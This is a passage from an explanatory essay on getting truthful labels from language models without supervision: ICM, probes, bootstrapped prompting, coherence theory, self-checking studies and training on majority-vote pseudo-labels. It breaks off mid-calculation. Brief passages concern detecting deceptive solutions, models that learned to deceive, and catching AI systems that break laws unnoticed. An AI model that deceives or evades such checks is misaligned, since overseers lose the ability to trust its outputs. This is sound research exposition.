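A probe whose answers stayed the same for every speaker would be better evidence of what the model itself takes to be true. But if nearly all the training texts contained the same misconception, every speaker might share it, and the probe could give the same wrong answer for all of them.

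## Can a model label data correctly by making its answers fit together?

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) compares each statement only with its own negation, so a probe can satisfy it by tracking the word "Banana". A stricter method would compare the answers to many different questions. If someone has marked "cats are mammals" and "dogs are mammals" as true and "trout are mammals" as false, you can guess how they will mark "horses are mammals", which you couldn't do if they had marked the statements at random.

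*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM starts with a pretrained model and a list of unlabelled claims, and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to the model's own probabilities. It does not use the model's activations. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

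### The score

To score a set of labels, the algorithm takes each claim in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to this claim's label. Then

score = α × (sum of the logarithms of these probabilities) − (penalty for contradictions)

The first part is called mutual predictability. The logarithm is 0 for a label to which the model assigns probability 1 and very negative for one to which it assigns a probability near 0, so a few labels that fit badly can greatly lower the total. The number α sets how much this part counts. Wen and colleagues start it at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

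The researchers supply simple rules that define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. Without such rules, labelling everything "True" would get a high score, because a model that has just read a hundred "True" labels will confidently predict another.

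At α = 50, however, the penalty for a contradiction is tiny. The formula counts each contradicting pair twice, once in each order, so the pair lowers the score by 2, about as much as a 4% drop in the probability of a single label. This may explain why Wen and colleagues found many contradictions left over when they only maximised the score. They added a step that repairs contradictions directly.

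### A search with four claims

Suppose the claims are sums, and the search has already labelled "5 + 5 = 8" as true, "3 + 4 = 7" as true and "2 + 6 = 9" as false. The first label is wrong, which is normal at this stage because the search starts from a handful of random labels, usually eight. The next step goes like this:

1. The algorithm picks another claim, "5 + 5 = 10", and gives it the label that the model finds likelier in view of the other three. Say that is "True".
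2. Now 5 + 5 is both 8 and 10. The algorithm tries every way of labelling these two claims that removes the contradiction, and keeps the one with the highest score.
3. It compares the new score with the old one. If the score has gone up, the new labels stay. If it has gone down, they may still stay, but this becomes less likely the bigger the drop and the longer the search has run.

With some invented probabilities for the four labels (in the order 5 + 5 = 8, 5 + 5 = 10, 3 + 4 = 7, 2 + 6 = 9), the scores might be:

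| "5 + 5 = 8" | "5 + 5 = 10" | Probability of each label given the others | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 2 | −119 |
| True | False | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 | 0 | −256 |
| False | False | 0.7, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | −115 |
| False | True | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | −21 |

The bottom row has the best score because its labels all follow ordinary arithmetic, so each is easy to guess from the rest. If the three original labels scored −141, the algorithm accepts the change. The algorithm makes the repair before it compares scores, so a correct new label can overturn an old mistake. Otherwise, it might reject the new label for disagreeing with the existing ones.

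Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from settling too soon. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 3 has a 74% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 10% chance at the thousandth.

Unlike CCS, ICM has some protection against getting every answer backwards, because its labels are the words "True" and "False", which the model already understands. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims. The first two are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the other two are the reverse. Labelling the first two true and the other two false is logically consistent, but so is the opposite labelling. The model gives the first labelling a higher probability because of what it learned about harm in pretraining.

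### Results where the answers are known

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks with Llama 3.1 models. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and in Alpaca, it judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The table gives the accuracy after fine-tuning on each set of labels, except in the last column, which gives the accuracy of a CCS probe at its best layer with no fine-tuning. A gold label is an answer known to be correct from a source outside the model.

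| Task | ICM's labels | Labels from people | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers) | 65.2% | 53.0% |

The Alpaca result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the human labels that ICM beat were a noisy version of the test labels. Each training label came from one crowdworker, while each test label was the majority view of four people.

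The researchers say they were "very skeptical" of the results at first. To make sure they hadn't accidentally trained on the correct labels, they deleted those labels from a copy of the data and ran ICM again. One of them also reproduced the findings with different code and a different model.

Gold labels still leaked into the search, at least for TruthfulQA. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, point out that the consistency rule for this dataset required answers with the same gold label to get the same label from the search. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government, and the dataset offers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all wrong. Under the rule, these four answers must be labelled either all true or all false. They can't all be the biggest, so they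 must all be false.

The leak can't explain all of the TruthfulQA result, though, because Wen and colleagues got only moderately worse results there when they removed the rule. On Alpaca the rule was essential, because without it the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had their mistakes placed at random, and these worked clearly worse. So the models' tolerance for mistakes doesn't fully explain why ICM's labels work. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own idea of the concept. If so, the remaining mistakes probably fit that idea too, and more checking by the same model may not remove them.

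### Doing better than the labellers

The case for ICM is strongest on tasks that people label badly. Wen and colleagues tested whether five hired annotators could tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The annotators were right about 60% of the time. A model using ICM's labels reached 80%, the same as with gold labels, which came from the bloggers' self-reported gender.

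It is less clear how much of this is due to ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% just by asking the same model, compared with roughly 65% in the original experiment, and they aren't sure why the results differ. The model was already better than the annotators before any search for coherent labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, have since applied ICM to moral judgements, where it is hard to say what the gold labels would be.

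Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train reward models. The first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku picked the better answer 75.0% of the time when trained on ICM's labels and 72.2% when trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of its comparisons against one trained with the human-label reward model. Both assistants performed much worse than the Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic released, which had much more training and won 92% of its comparisons against the human-label assistant.

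The revised paper replaced this experiment with one on Claude 4 Sonnet, and the result is more mixed. With 5,000 comparisons each, the reward model trained on human labels was better on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. It reached 66% on two hard test sets, one of them in maths, where most of the other reward models were close to guessing. The ICM reward model did beat one trained on 512 human labels. The assistants trained with the two 5,000-comparison reward models scored about even overall, with the ICM one ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and code. But the judge was a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model.

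### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM had to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems where only one contained the word "sun". That poem always counted as the better one, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better.

ICM did no better than guessing. A rule about the sun would have made the labels perfectly predictable, but the model didn't already associate a poem's quality with the sun, so the search couldn't find the rule. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model. This limits ICM's use for discovery, since it can't find a distinction the model has never made, however well that distinction would fit the data.

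### A cheaper way to get most of the gain

ICM is slow. Every time the algorithm considers a label, it has to score all the labels it already has, so the cost grows with the square of their number. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples. They wondered which parts of the method did the work, and tried a simpler one, bootstrapped prompting:

1. Ask the model to label some claims with no examples in the prompt.
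2. Put eight of those claims in a prompt with the model's labels, half of them true and half false, and have it label a new batch.
3. Put labels from that batch in a longer prompt, with 32 or 128 examples, and repeat.

In the best version, the researchers also fixed contradictions after each round. If two solutions to a problem gave different answers, only the one that the model rated higher could keep the label "true". This version closed 83–100% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many gold-labelled examples, and it labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

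Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of what it achieved with gold-labelled examples. Much of the improvement on these datasets therefore comes from the examples showing the model what kind of task it is doing and what form the answer should take, rather than from finding the right labels. Correct labels still helped on GSM8K, where the model levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached 68% with gold labels.

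Shrivastava and colleagues then increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Accuracy with gold labels rose by about 10 points. Accuracy with the model's own labels mostly stayed the same, but collapsed to 50–55% in some runs. They think the larger set of gold labels taught the model something new, and that its own labels couldn't. They didn't test ICM at this size.

They had trouble getting ICM to work at all. They used the original code, with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed, but the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at the peak would require checking the labels against the correct answers.

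### Coherence as a short description

Why should answers that fit together be true at all? Qiu and colleagues approach this by defining coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers:

coherence = log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer, given the first) + …

and so on through the set. Their example is about sauces. A model expects that a person has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with a probability of 30%, and never on just one of them. The other 70% is divided equally among four combinations: mustard or something else on the burger, with ketchup or something else on the fries.

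For burgers alone, mustard has a probability of 35% and mayonnaise 30%. For fries alone, ketchup likewise beats mayonnaise. But mustard and ketchup together have a probability of only 17.5%, so the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, even though it isn't the best answer to either question.

The most coherent answers are also the ones with the shortest description, in a code based on what the model expects. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely messages, and a message with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits. Mayonnaise twice takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. A long list of answers can have a short description if they all follow a pattern the model knows.

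ICM is closely related to this but not an exact case of it, because ICM predicts each label from all the others, whereas coherence uses only the earlier ones.

### What the theory guarantees

Statisticians have long preferred short descriptions as a protection against overfitting, and Qiu and colleagues use this to prove a bound on accuracy. Suppose someone has N questions with correct answers, picked at random from a larger set. They choose the answers to the whole set that best combine matching those N with being coherent. If the correct answers to the whole set take L bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ,

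accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4L + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

When N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 85% if L is 50 bits and at least 55% if L is 500 bits. If L is 2,500 bits, there is no guarantee.

The bound depends on L, which is small only if the model, after seeing some of the correct answers, assigns the rest probabilities close to 1. If the model has learned a misconception, it needs more bits to encode the correct answers and fewer to encode answers that fit the misconception. The bound is therefore only as good as the pretrained model, which supplies the method's hidden supervision.

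A further theorem shows that the model with the best guaranteed minimum performance is the one whose predictions are closest to the process that generated the data. The closest available is usually a pretrained model. The theorem depends on a condition about very unlucky outcomes, whose probability must be far below one in a quadrillion if the answers take 50 bits. Qiu and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They also warn that a method with the best worst-case guarantee may do worse than others in ordinary cases, and they haven't compared theirs with any others.

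The bound also requires some correct labels, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a pretrained model can replace these labels because training has already made it fit a great many correct examples, but their argument is heuristic.

Experiments give some support to the idea that correct answers fit together better than wrong ones. Researchers asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard maths problems and for wrong but convincing ones, then had a very small model judge them. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time, but when it compared solutions to related problems, the honest ones fitted together better. This may be because a liar has to avoid many truths that would expose the lie. It is an open question whether this would work on a model that had learned to deceive rather than been told to.

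Qiu and colleagues accept that the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false if the truth is no more coherent than the model's average answer. Coherence can also come from something other than content, such as style. In an example that they admit is slightly cherry-picked, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answer twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, each time with its other answers in view. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

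### Harder tests

GSM8K and similar datasets are easy for these methods because about half of the claims are true, every claim has a definite answer, and nothing in the data is more salient than the truth. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages. They tried several kinds of probe, including CCS, and used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it gives similar labels with much less computation.

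In the first test, the model judged which of two solutions to a maths problem was more correct. The researchers added a line to the prompt in which the user is unsure but mentions an answer given by a professor. That answer matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks to one of the solutions usually lowered scores by less than 5 points, and changing the tense lowered them by less than 2. Cluster normalisation, which had helped probes to ignore "Banana", barely changed the professor's influence.

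The second test used statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. When the researchers asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method labelled the statements by political leaning, as intended. When they asked whether it was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the political leaning better than the facts. This included bootstrapped prompting, even though the researchers stated the question plainly in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had found something similar with probes and invented characters, but here the distraction was already in the data.

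The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and noncommittal about the opinions. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in the scores came from within the maths questions. A method that treated both kinds of question alike would get 50%, and one that was confident only about the maths would get close to 100%. None of the methods without gold labels for the task reached 60%.

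A low figure can have more than one cause. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that some methods had only learned to tell maths from politics. More worryingly, bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

In maths, at least, CCS and PCA did as well when every solution in the training set was wrong as they did on balanced data, or better. When every solution was correct they did much worse, as expected. The first result is surprising because if every solution is wrong, every text ending in "True" is false and every text ending in "False" is true, so subtracting the average activation for each ending, as CCS does, should remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word. Canavan and colleagues don't explain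 the difference between the two results. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more in how wrong they look, which would leave the probe some differences to detect.

They proposed combining many probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth, and adding supervision from an easy task with known answers, in this case comparing the sizes of numbers. Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that didn't track political leaning instead of truth in the PolitiFact test. These combinations failed a similar test on online comments, where they were supposed to detect sexually explicit comments but mostly detected toxic ones.

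### Failures that nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues could report all this because they had the correct answers. Someone using these methods in practice won't have them, since anyone who has the correct answers has little need for the methods.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 political statements by the speaker's politics, marking every left-wing statement "true" and every right-wing one "false". If politics and accuracy are unrelated in this set, about half of the labels are wrong. But the model can confidently predict each label from the others, no statement is labeled both true and false, and running the method again would probably produce much the same labels. The ICM score would be high because the labels follow a single concept, so it wouldn't show that the concept is politics rather than accuracy.

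In this case, people might spot the pattern by reading some of the labels, since they can recognise a left-wing statement. This would be much harder if people didn't recognise the concept, or if the labellers shared the model's bias. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. No one could test the method on real cases beforehand, and it might appear to work until something went badly wrong.

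They recommend testing new methods on datasets that reproduce these difficulties and have known answers. These datasets would expose a method that follows professors or political parties, but someone has to think of a distraction before building a dataset around it.

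## How much evidence is a model's agreement with itself?

Someone with no correct answers to compare a model's labels against can still ask the model to check them. The model might approve the same claim in response to ten differently worded questions. How much evidence these approvals add up to depends on how likely they are to all be wrong at once.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who isn't sure of a train's departure time and checks it by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the mental picture can't confirm anything unless it can itself be tested, because "justification consists in appealing to something independent". He compares this check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

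Wittgenstein was arguing about whether a person could have a private language, with no standard for using its words correctly except what seemed correct to that person. The newspaper example also applies outside that argument. A second copy of a newspaper would reveal a smudged figure in the first, but not a reporter's mistake, because every copy contains it. Similarly, asking a model the same question again can expose a chance slip, but probably not a misconception it learned in training.

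The pictured timetable would be better evidence if the traveller had often checked such memories against real timetables and found them accurate. The independent check would then have happened earlier.

### A gauge that certifies itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a related problem in 2000. Roxanne has no idea whether her fuel gauge is reliable. Titelbaum sets out her reasoning roughly like this:

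1. The gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full.
2. She puts these two facts together and concludes that the gauge was right this time.
3. She does the same on many other days, and by her reckoning the gauge is right every time.
4. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Imagine a driver who never looks in her fuel tank. She judges how full it is by reading the gauge, then counts each reading as correct because it matches her judgment. A gauge stuck on "full" would earn the same perfect record, so the record is no evidence that hers works. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

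In *Bootstrap and rollback*, Kallestrup (2012) discusses the problem as Vogel and Stewart Cohen (2002) raised it. It affects theories on which people can gain knowledge from a reliable source before they know it is reliable. If Roxanne's gauge works, such a theory may count her beliefs about the fuel as knowledge, and it is then hard to say which later step in her reasoning she isn't entitled to take.

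Circular reasoning of this sort is also hard to ban completely, because people have to use their senses to test their senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* finds no completely satisfactory solution. It is more definite that a circular argument can't restore trust in a source that someone already has reason to doubt. Language models are such sources, because they are known to make mistakes.

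A model that writes a test and its answer key, then takes the test, is in much the same position as Roxanne. A high score would show that its answers are repeatable. Roxanne could check the gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. The dipstick might be wrong too, but a stuck gauge wouldn't affect its reading.

### Ten favourable checks

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each check gives the right verdict 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A favourable check changes the odds that the claim is true as follows:

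new odds = old odds × P(favourable if true) ÷ P(favourable if false)

The odds start at 1 to 1, so one favourable check makes them 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1, which is a probability of 70%. If the checks are independent, each further favourable one multiplies the odds by 2.33. Ten favourable checks bring them to about 4,784 to 1, a probability of over 99.9%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten checks merely repeat a single judgement. Then

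P(ten favourable if true) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.163

P(ten favourable if false) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.060

The odds are now only about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% probability that the claim is true. The nine extra checks raised that probability by three percentage points.

It may seem odd that a 20% chance of repetition does so much damage. The reason is that unanimity is itself a sign of repetition. Ten independent checks would all approve a true claim only about 3% of the time, while ten repetitions of one judgement would do so 70% of the time. Seeing ten approvals therefore raises the chance that they are repetitions from 20% to about 90%. Even a small initial chance matters:

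| Chance that all ten checks repeat one judgement | Probability that the claim is true after ten approvals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 100% | 70% |

On these assumptions, nine approvals and one objection would be better evidence than ten approvals, because the objection would prove that the checks weren't all repeating one judgement. The probability would then be 99.9%. In practice, a model's answers usually vary a little at random, so it may object once in ten tries even if the nine approvals all come from the same misconception.

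Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure how much two checks' errors depend on each other. If each check is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 9% of the questions. If both are instead wrong on 25%, a second approval raises the probability that a claim is true from 70% to only 72%, compared with 84% if the errors were independent.

### Does coherence make truth likelier?

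When a model checks a single claim, it can only approve it or object to it. But a model can also produce many different claims that support one another, and philosophers have long argued about whether mutual support makes claims more likely to be true. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together. An obvious difficulty is that a well-written novel can be more coherent than reality, as Olsson (2002) mentions in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*

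The philosopher C. I. Lewis made a strong case in 1946 that coherence is evidence of truth, using the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. There are many ways to be wrong, so mistaken witnesses would be unlikely to agree by chance.

Suppose one of the 101 people in a building committed a robbery. Each witness names the robber 10% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other 100 at random. The middle column below gives the probability that the person they all name is guilty. The last column gives the same probability for witnesses who know nothing and pick any of the 101 at random.

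| Witnesses who name the same person | Each is right 10% of the time | Each knows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 55% | 1% |
| 3 | 93% | 1% |

Agreement among three witnesses who are usually wrong can be good evidence, but only because each is somewhat better than a random guess. Lewis accepted that coherence could strengthen existing credibility but not create it.

Laurence BonJour (1985) disagreed, arguing that independent witnesses need no initial credibility if they agree closely enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sketches a proof that he was wrong, at least on the usual definitions. Two reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one doesn't change the probability of the other. Each report then multiplies the odds separately, as the ten checks did. A report with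 no credibility of its own multiplies the odds by 1, so any number of such reports would leave the odds unchanged.

Coherentists have several replies. Michael Huemer, who had published an early version of the proof, later rejected its definitions. He suggested that a report lacks credibility of its own if it gives no support when the other witness doesn't confirm it. With this definition and a looser one of independence, agreement can provide support, although Huemer hasn't shown that it must. William Roche reads BonJour as meaning only that each report leaves its claim 50% likely. The claim may have started well below that, in which case the report did have some credibility in Lewis's sense. Ted Poston argues that the result depends on framing the question in terms of probability, and that a theory based on how well beliefs explain one another can avoid it.

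Even when sources are independent and their claims have some initial credibility, the more coherent of two sets of claims isn't always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003 using two sets of three claims. One set is more likely to be true if the sources are less reliable, and the other if the sources are more reliable. A measure of coherence that depends only on the claims ranks the sets the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Olsson reached a similar result by a different route in 2005.

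These theorems show that greater coherence doesn't guarantee a higher likelihood of truth, but coherence might still be a useful guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was also more likely to be true in most cases.

Labelling by coherence relies on a language model's answers having some initial credibility, and the coherentist has a fairly good case that they do. A pretrained model learned from text by people who had observed the world, and its answers on many subjects are better than guesses.

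Independence is the weaker point because all the answers come from the same weights. A model's mistakes also don't vary as much as Lewis's argument requires. When Qwen misidentified an injected concept, it answered "apple" about three times out of four, so a second "apple" would add little evidence to the first. Mistakes do vary on some tasks, which is why counting the activation oracles' repeated answers gave some idea of which ones were right.

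### How independent are a model's checks?

A model can fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't apply what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities by showing models the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model could continue from there.

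Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the mistake is in the model's reply) ÷ (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake was the user's and 28% when it seemed to be its own, its blind spot would be 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average was 64.5% over 14 open models that didn't write out long reasoning before answering. Models trained to write out such reasoning had a small blind spot or none, so the average probably doesn't apply to many newer systems.

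The blind spot seems to come mostly from training. The example conversations used to train ordinary assistants rarely show anyone correcting a mistake they have made. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples, many of which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

Tsui had inserted all of these mistakes. When models saw their own real mistakes presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3–10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower limit on how many of their own mistakes they know enough to catch, since they may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. The reason makes little difference to anyone relying on the check, because it missed about nine in ten of the mistakes even without the blind spot.

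In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), the model saw its own answer to a trivia question, judged whether it was correct, and then answered again. Gemma 3 27B's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. These figures imply that an approval raises the chance that an answer is right to about 82%, while an objection lowers it to roughly 15%, so Gemma's objections are much more informative than its approvals.

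Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, especially implausible ones, than at rejecting its own. A model's own wrong answer is the one it rated most likely, so it should be harder for the model to reject than a wrong answer from elsewhere, even if the model doesn't favour its own answers.

Self-correction raised Gemma's accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, and its stated confidence barely predicted which changes would be right. Kumaran and colleagues measured how often each predictor ranked a successful correction above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Stated confidence scored 0.52, while a probe on the activation just after the answer scored 0.61. A similar probe on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.77.

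More recent models still produce work that needs checking. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks that its staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model might also favour its own output over better work by a person. This could lead it to choose its own hypothesis over a researcher's better one, and asking it again wouldn't remove the preference.

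### Signs of a mistake in the activations

The probe's small advantage over stated confidence suggests that activations contain information about mistakes that stated confidence doesn't reflect. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a more elaborate probe called Gnosis, a network with about 5 million weights, far fewer than most language models have. Gnosis takes in the language model's final-layer activations for the whole answer and records of how its attention heads moved information, then outputs a probability that the answer is correct. The language model's weights stay fixed.

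Ghasemabadi and Niu tested Gnosis on four models and scored it by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one. It reached 0.85–0.96 on competition maths, 0.83–0.89 on trivia and 0.74–0.82 on a test of academic knowledge. On trivia, the average probability the models gave the words in their answers scored only 0.63–0.79. Gnosis also usually did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model used as a judge, but Gemini did better on maths answers from the largest of the four models (0.92 against 0.85).

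A version of Gnosis trained on a model with 1.7 billion weights could also judge answers from a related model with 8 billion. It scored 0.84 on the larger model's trivia answers, compared with 0.86 for a version trained on that model, so the signs of a mistake seem similar across the model family.

Gnosis provides better evidence than another approval from the model, but it doesn't let the model certify itself. It learns which patterns go with mistakes from answers that somebody has already marked as right or wrong. Anyone who applies it to a hypothesis that nobody can mark yet has to assume that the same patterns still indicate mistakes, and a misconception that the model has learned thoroughly might not produce them.

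### When judging is easier than producing

Self-checking is most useful when a right answer is easier to recognise than to find, as in factorising. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn would succeed on the 23rd try, with 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only one multiplication.

The multiplication also doesn't depend on how the model found the factors or how confident it was in them. A model that rarely finds the factors could therefore propose hundreds of pairs and keep any that pass. It could still make a mistake in the multiplication, but a wrong pair would pass only if the mistake produced exactly 8,051, which is much less likely than the model approving a wrong answer because it looks plausible.

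There is no such procedure for checking a fact from memory, yet Gemma improved a little when it checked its trivia answers. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The model's first answer is the one it rates most likely as it writes, so the probabilities behind that choice are no grounds for rejecting the answer afterwards. Among Gemma's wrong answers, these probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which ones it would reject, while its stated confidence scored 0.74. The check therefore seems to use some information that the first answer didn't.

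An intervention supports this. When the researchers scrambled the model's representation of its answer, the model could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activation at one position, the line break after the answer, recovered about 74% of that ability. So the model had apparently evaluated its answer before it processed the request to check it.

Many hypotheses are not much easier to judge than to produce. If a model proposes that an untested material conducts electricity well, it can't check the claim with a simple calculation, the way it could check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors. It can reconsider its reasons and may find a gap in them, but its second opinion still relies on what it learned about similar materials. If that was misleading the first time, it will probably be misleading again.

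### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction between a model's answers is useful even when the answers are not independent. Suppose a model's output puts a material's melting point at 900 °C but also describes the material as liquid at 700 °C and the same pressure. At least one of these claims is false, even if the model's answers share many mistakes. If the claims had agreed, that would have been only weak evidence that they were true.

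Claims that seem to conflict can both be true, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three people talking about Tweety. One says that Tweety is a bird, another says that Tweety can't fly, and the third says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how the first two can both be right. An apparent conflict like this is a reason to look for more information before deciding whether to reject either claim.

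Even a real contradiction doesn't show which claim is false. In 1973, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a method for choosing among conflicting "truth-candidates", meaning claims with something in their favour. His method is to find each consistent set of claims to which no other candidate can be added without a contradiction, then choose the most plausible set. If the model had made eight other claims that fitted with either melting point, there would be two such sets, each with those eight claims and one of the melting points. Both sets are consistent, so the choice depends entirely on plausibility. If the same model judges their plausibility, it could easily keep the false claim and discard the true one.

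## What happens when a model is trained on its own answers?

If a model keeps a false claim and discards a true one, someone may still catch the mistake in its output. Training on the false claim makes the model more likely to repeat it, so asking again is even less likely to expose the mistake.

Researchers trained models on their own answers long before today's language models. Suppose someone has a thousand animal photographs with correct labels and a million without labels. They can train a network on the thousand, have it label the rest, and then train it on those labels as if they were correct. This method is called pseudo-labelling, and the labels the network makes are called pseudo-labels.

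Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) found in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that a simple version of pseudo-labelling overfits to wrong labels, a problem known as confirmation bias. A network that labels a wolf as a dog is then trained on that label, and may become more confident in the error with each pass through the data. Blending pairs of training images and their labels reduced the bias, as did including a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every batch (the group of examples used for each update of the weights). The second change requires some labels already known to be correct. With both changes, pseudo-labelling did better on standard image tests than the best earlier methods.

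### Rewarding the majority answer

A language model can answer the same question many times, and its most frequent answer can serve as a pseudo-label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on the questions of a test without using the answers. For each question, the method works like this:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, with some randomness so that they differ.
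2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one, which becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions for training. Each earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question. It makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
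5. The updated model goes on to the next batch, so later pseudo-labels come from a model that earlier ones have already changed.

If all the solutions to a question agree, they all have the average reward, and the question has no effect on the weights.

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, and on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder problems. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were right.

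| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 | 83.4 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8 | 83.2 | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 63.7 | 4.6 | 10.0 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one of the tests also improved its results on the others. The method was much less useful on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where the model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

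### A question the model usually gets wrong

It isn't obvious why this should work, because the majority can be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time. The chance that at least three out of five answers are right is

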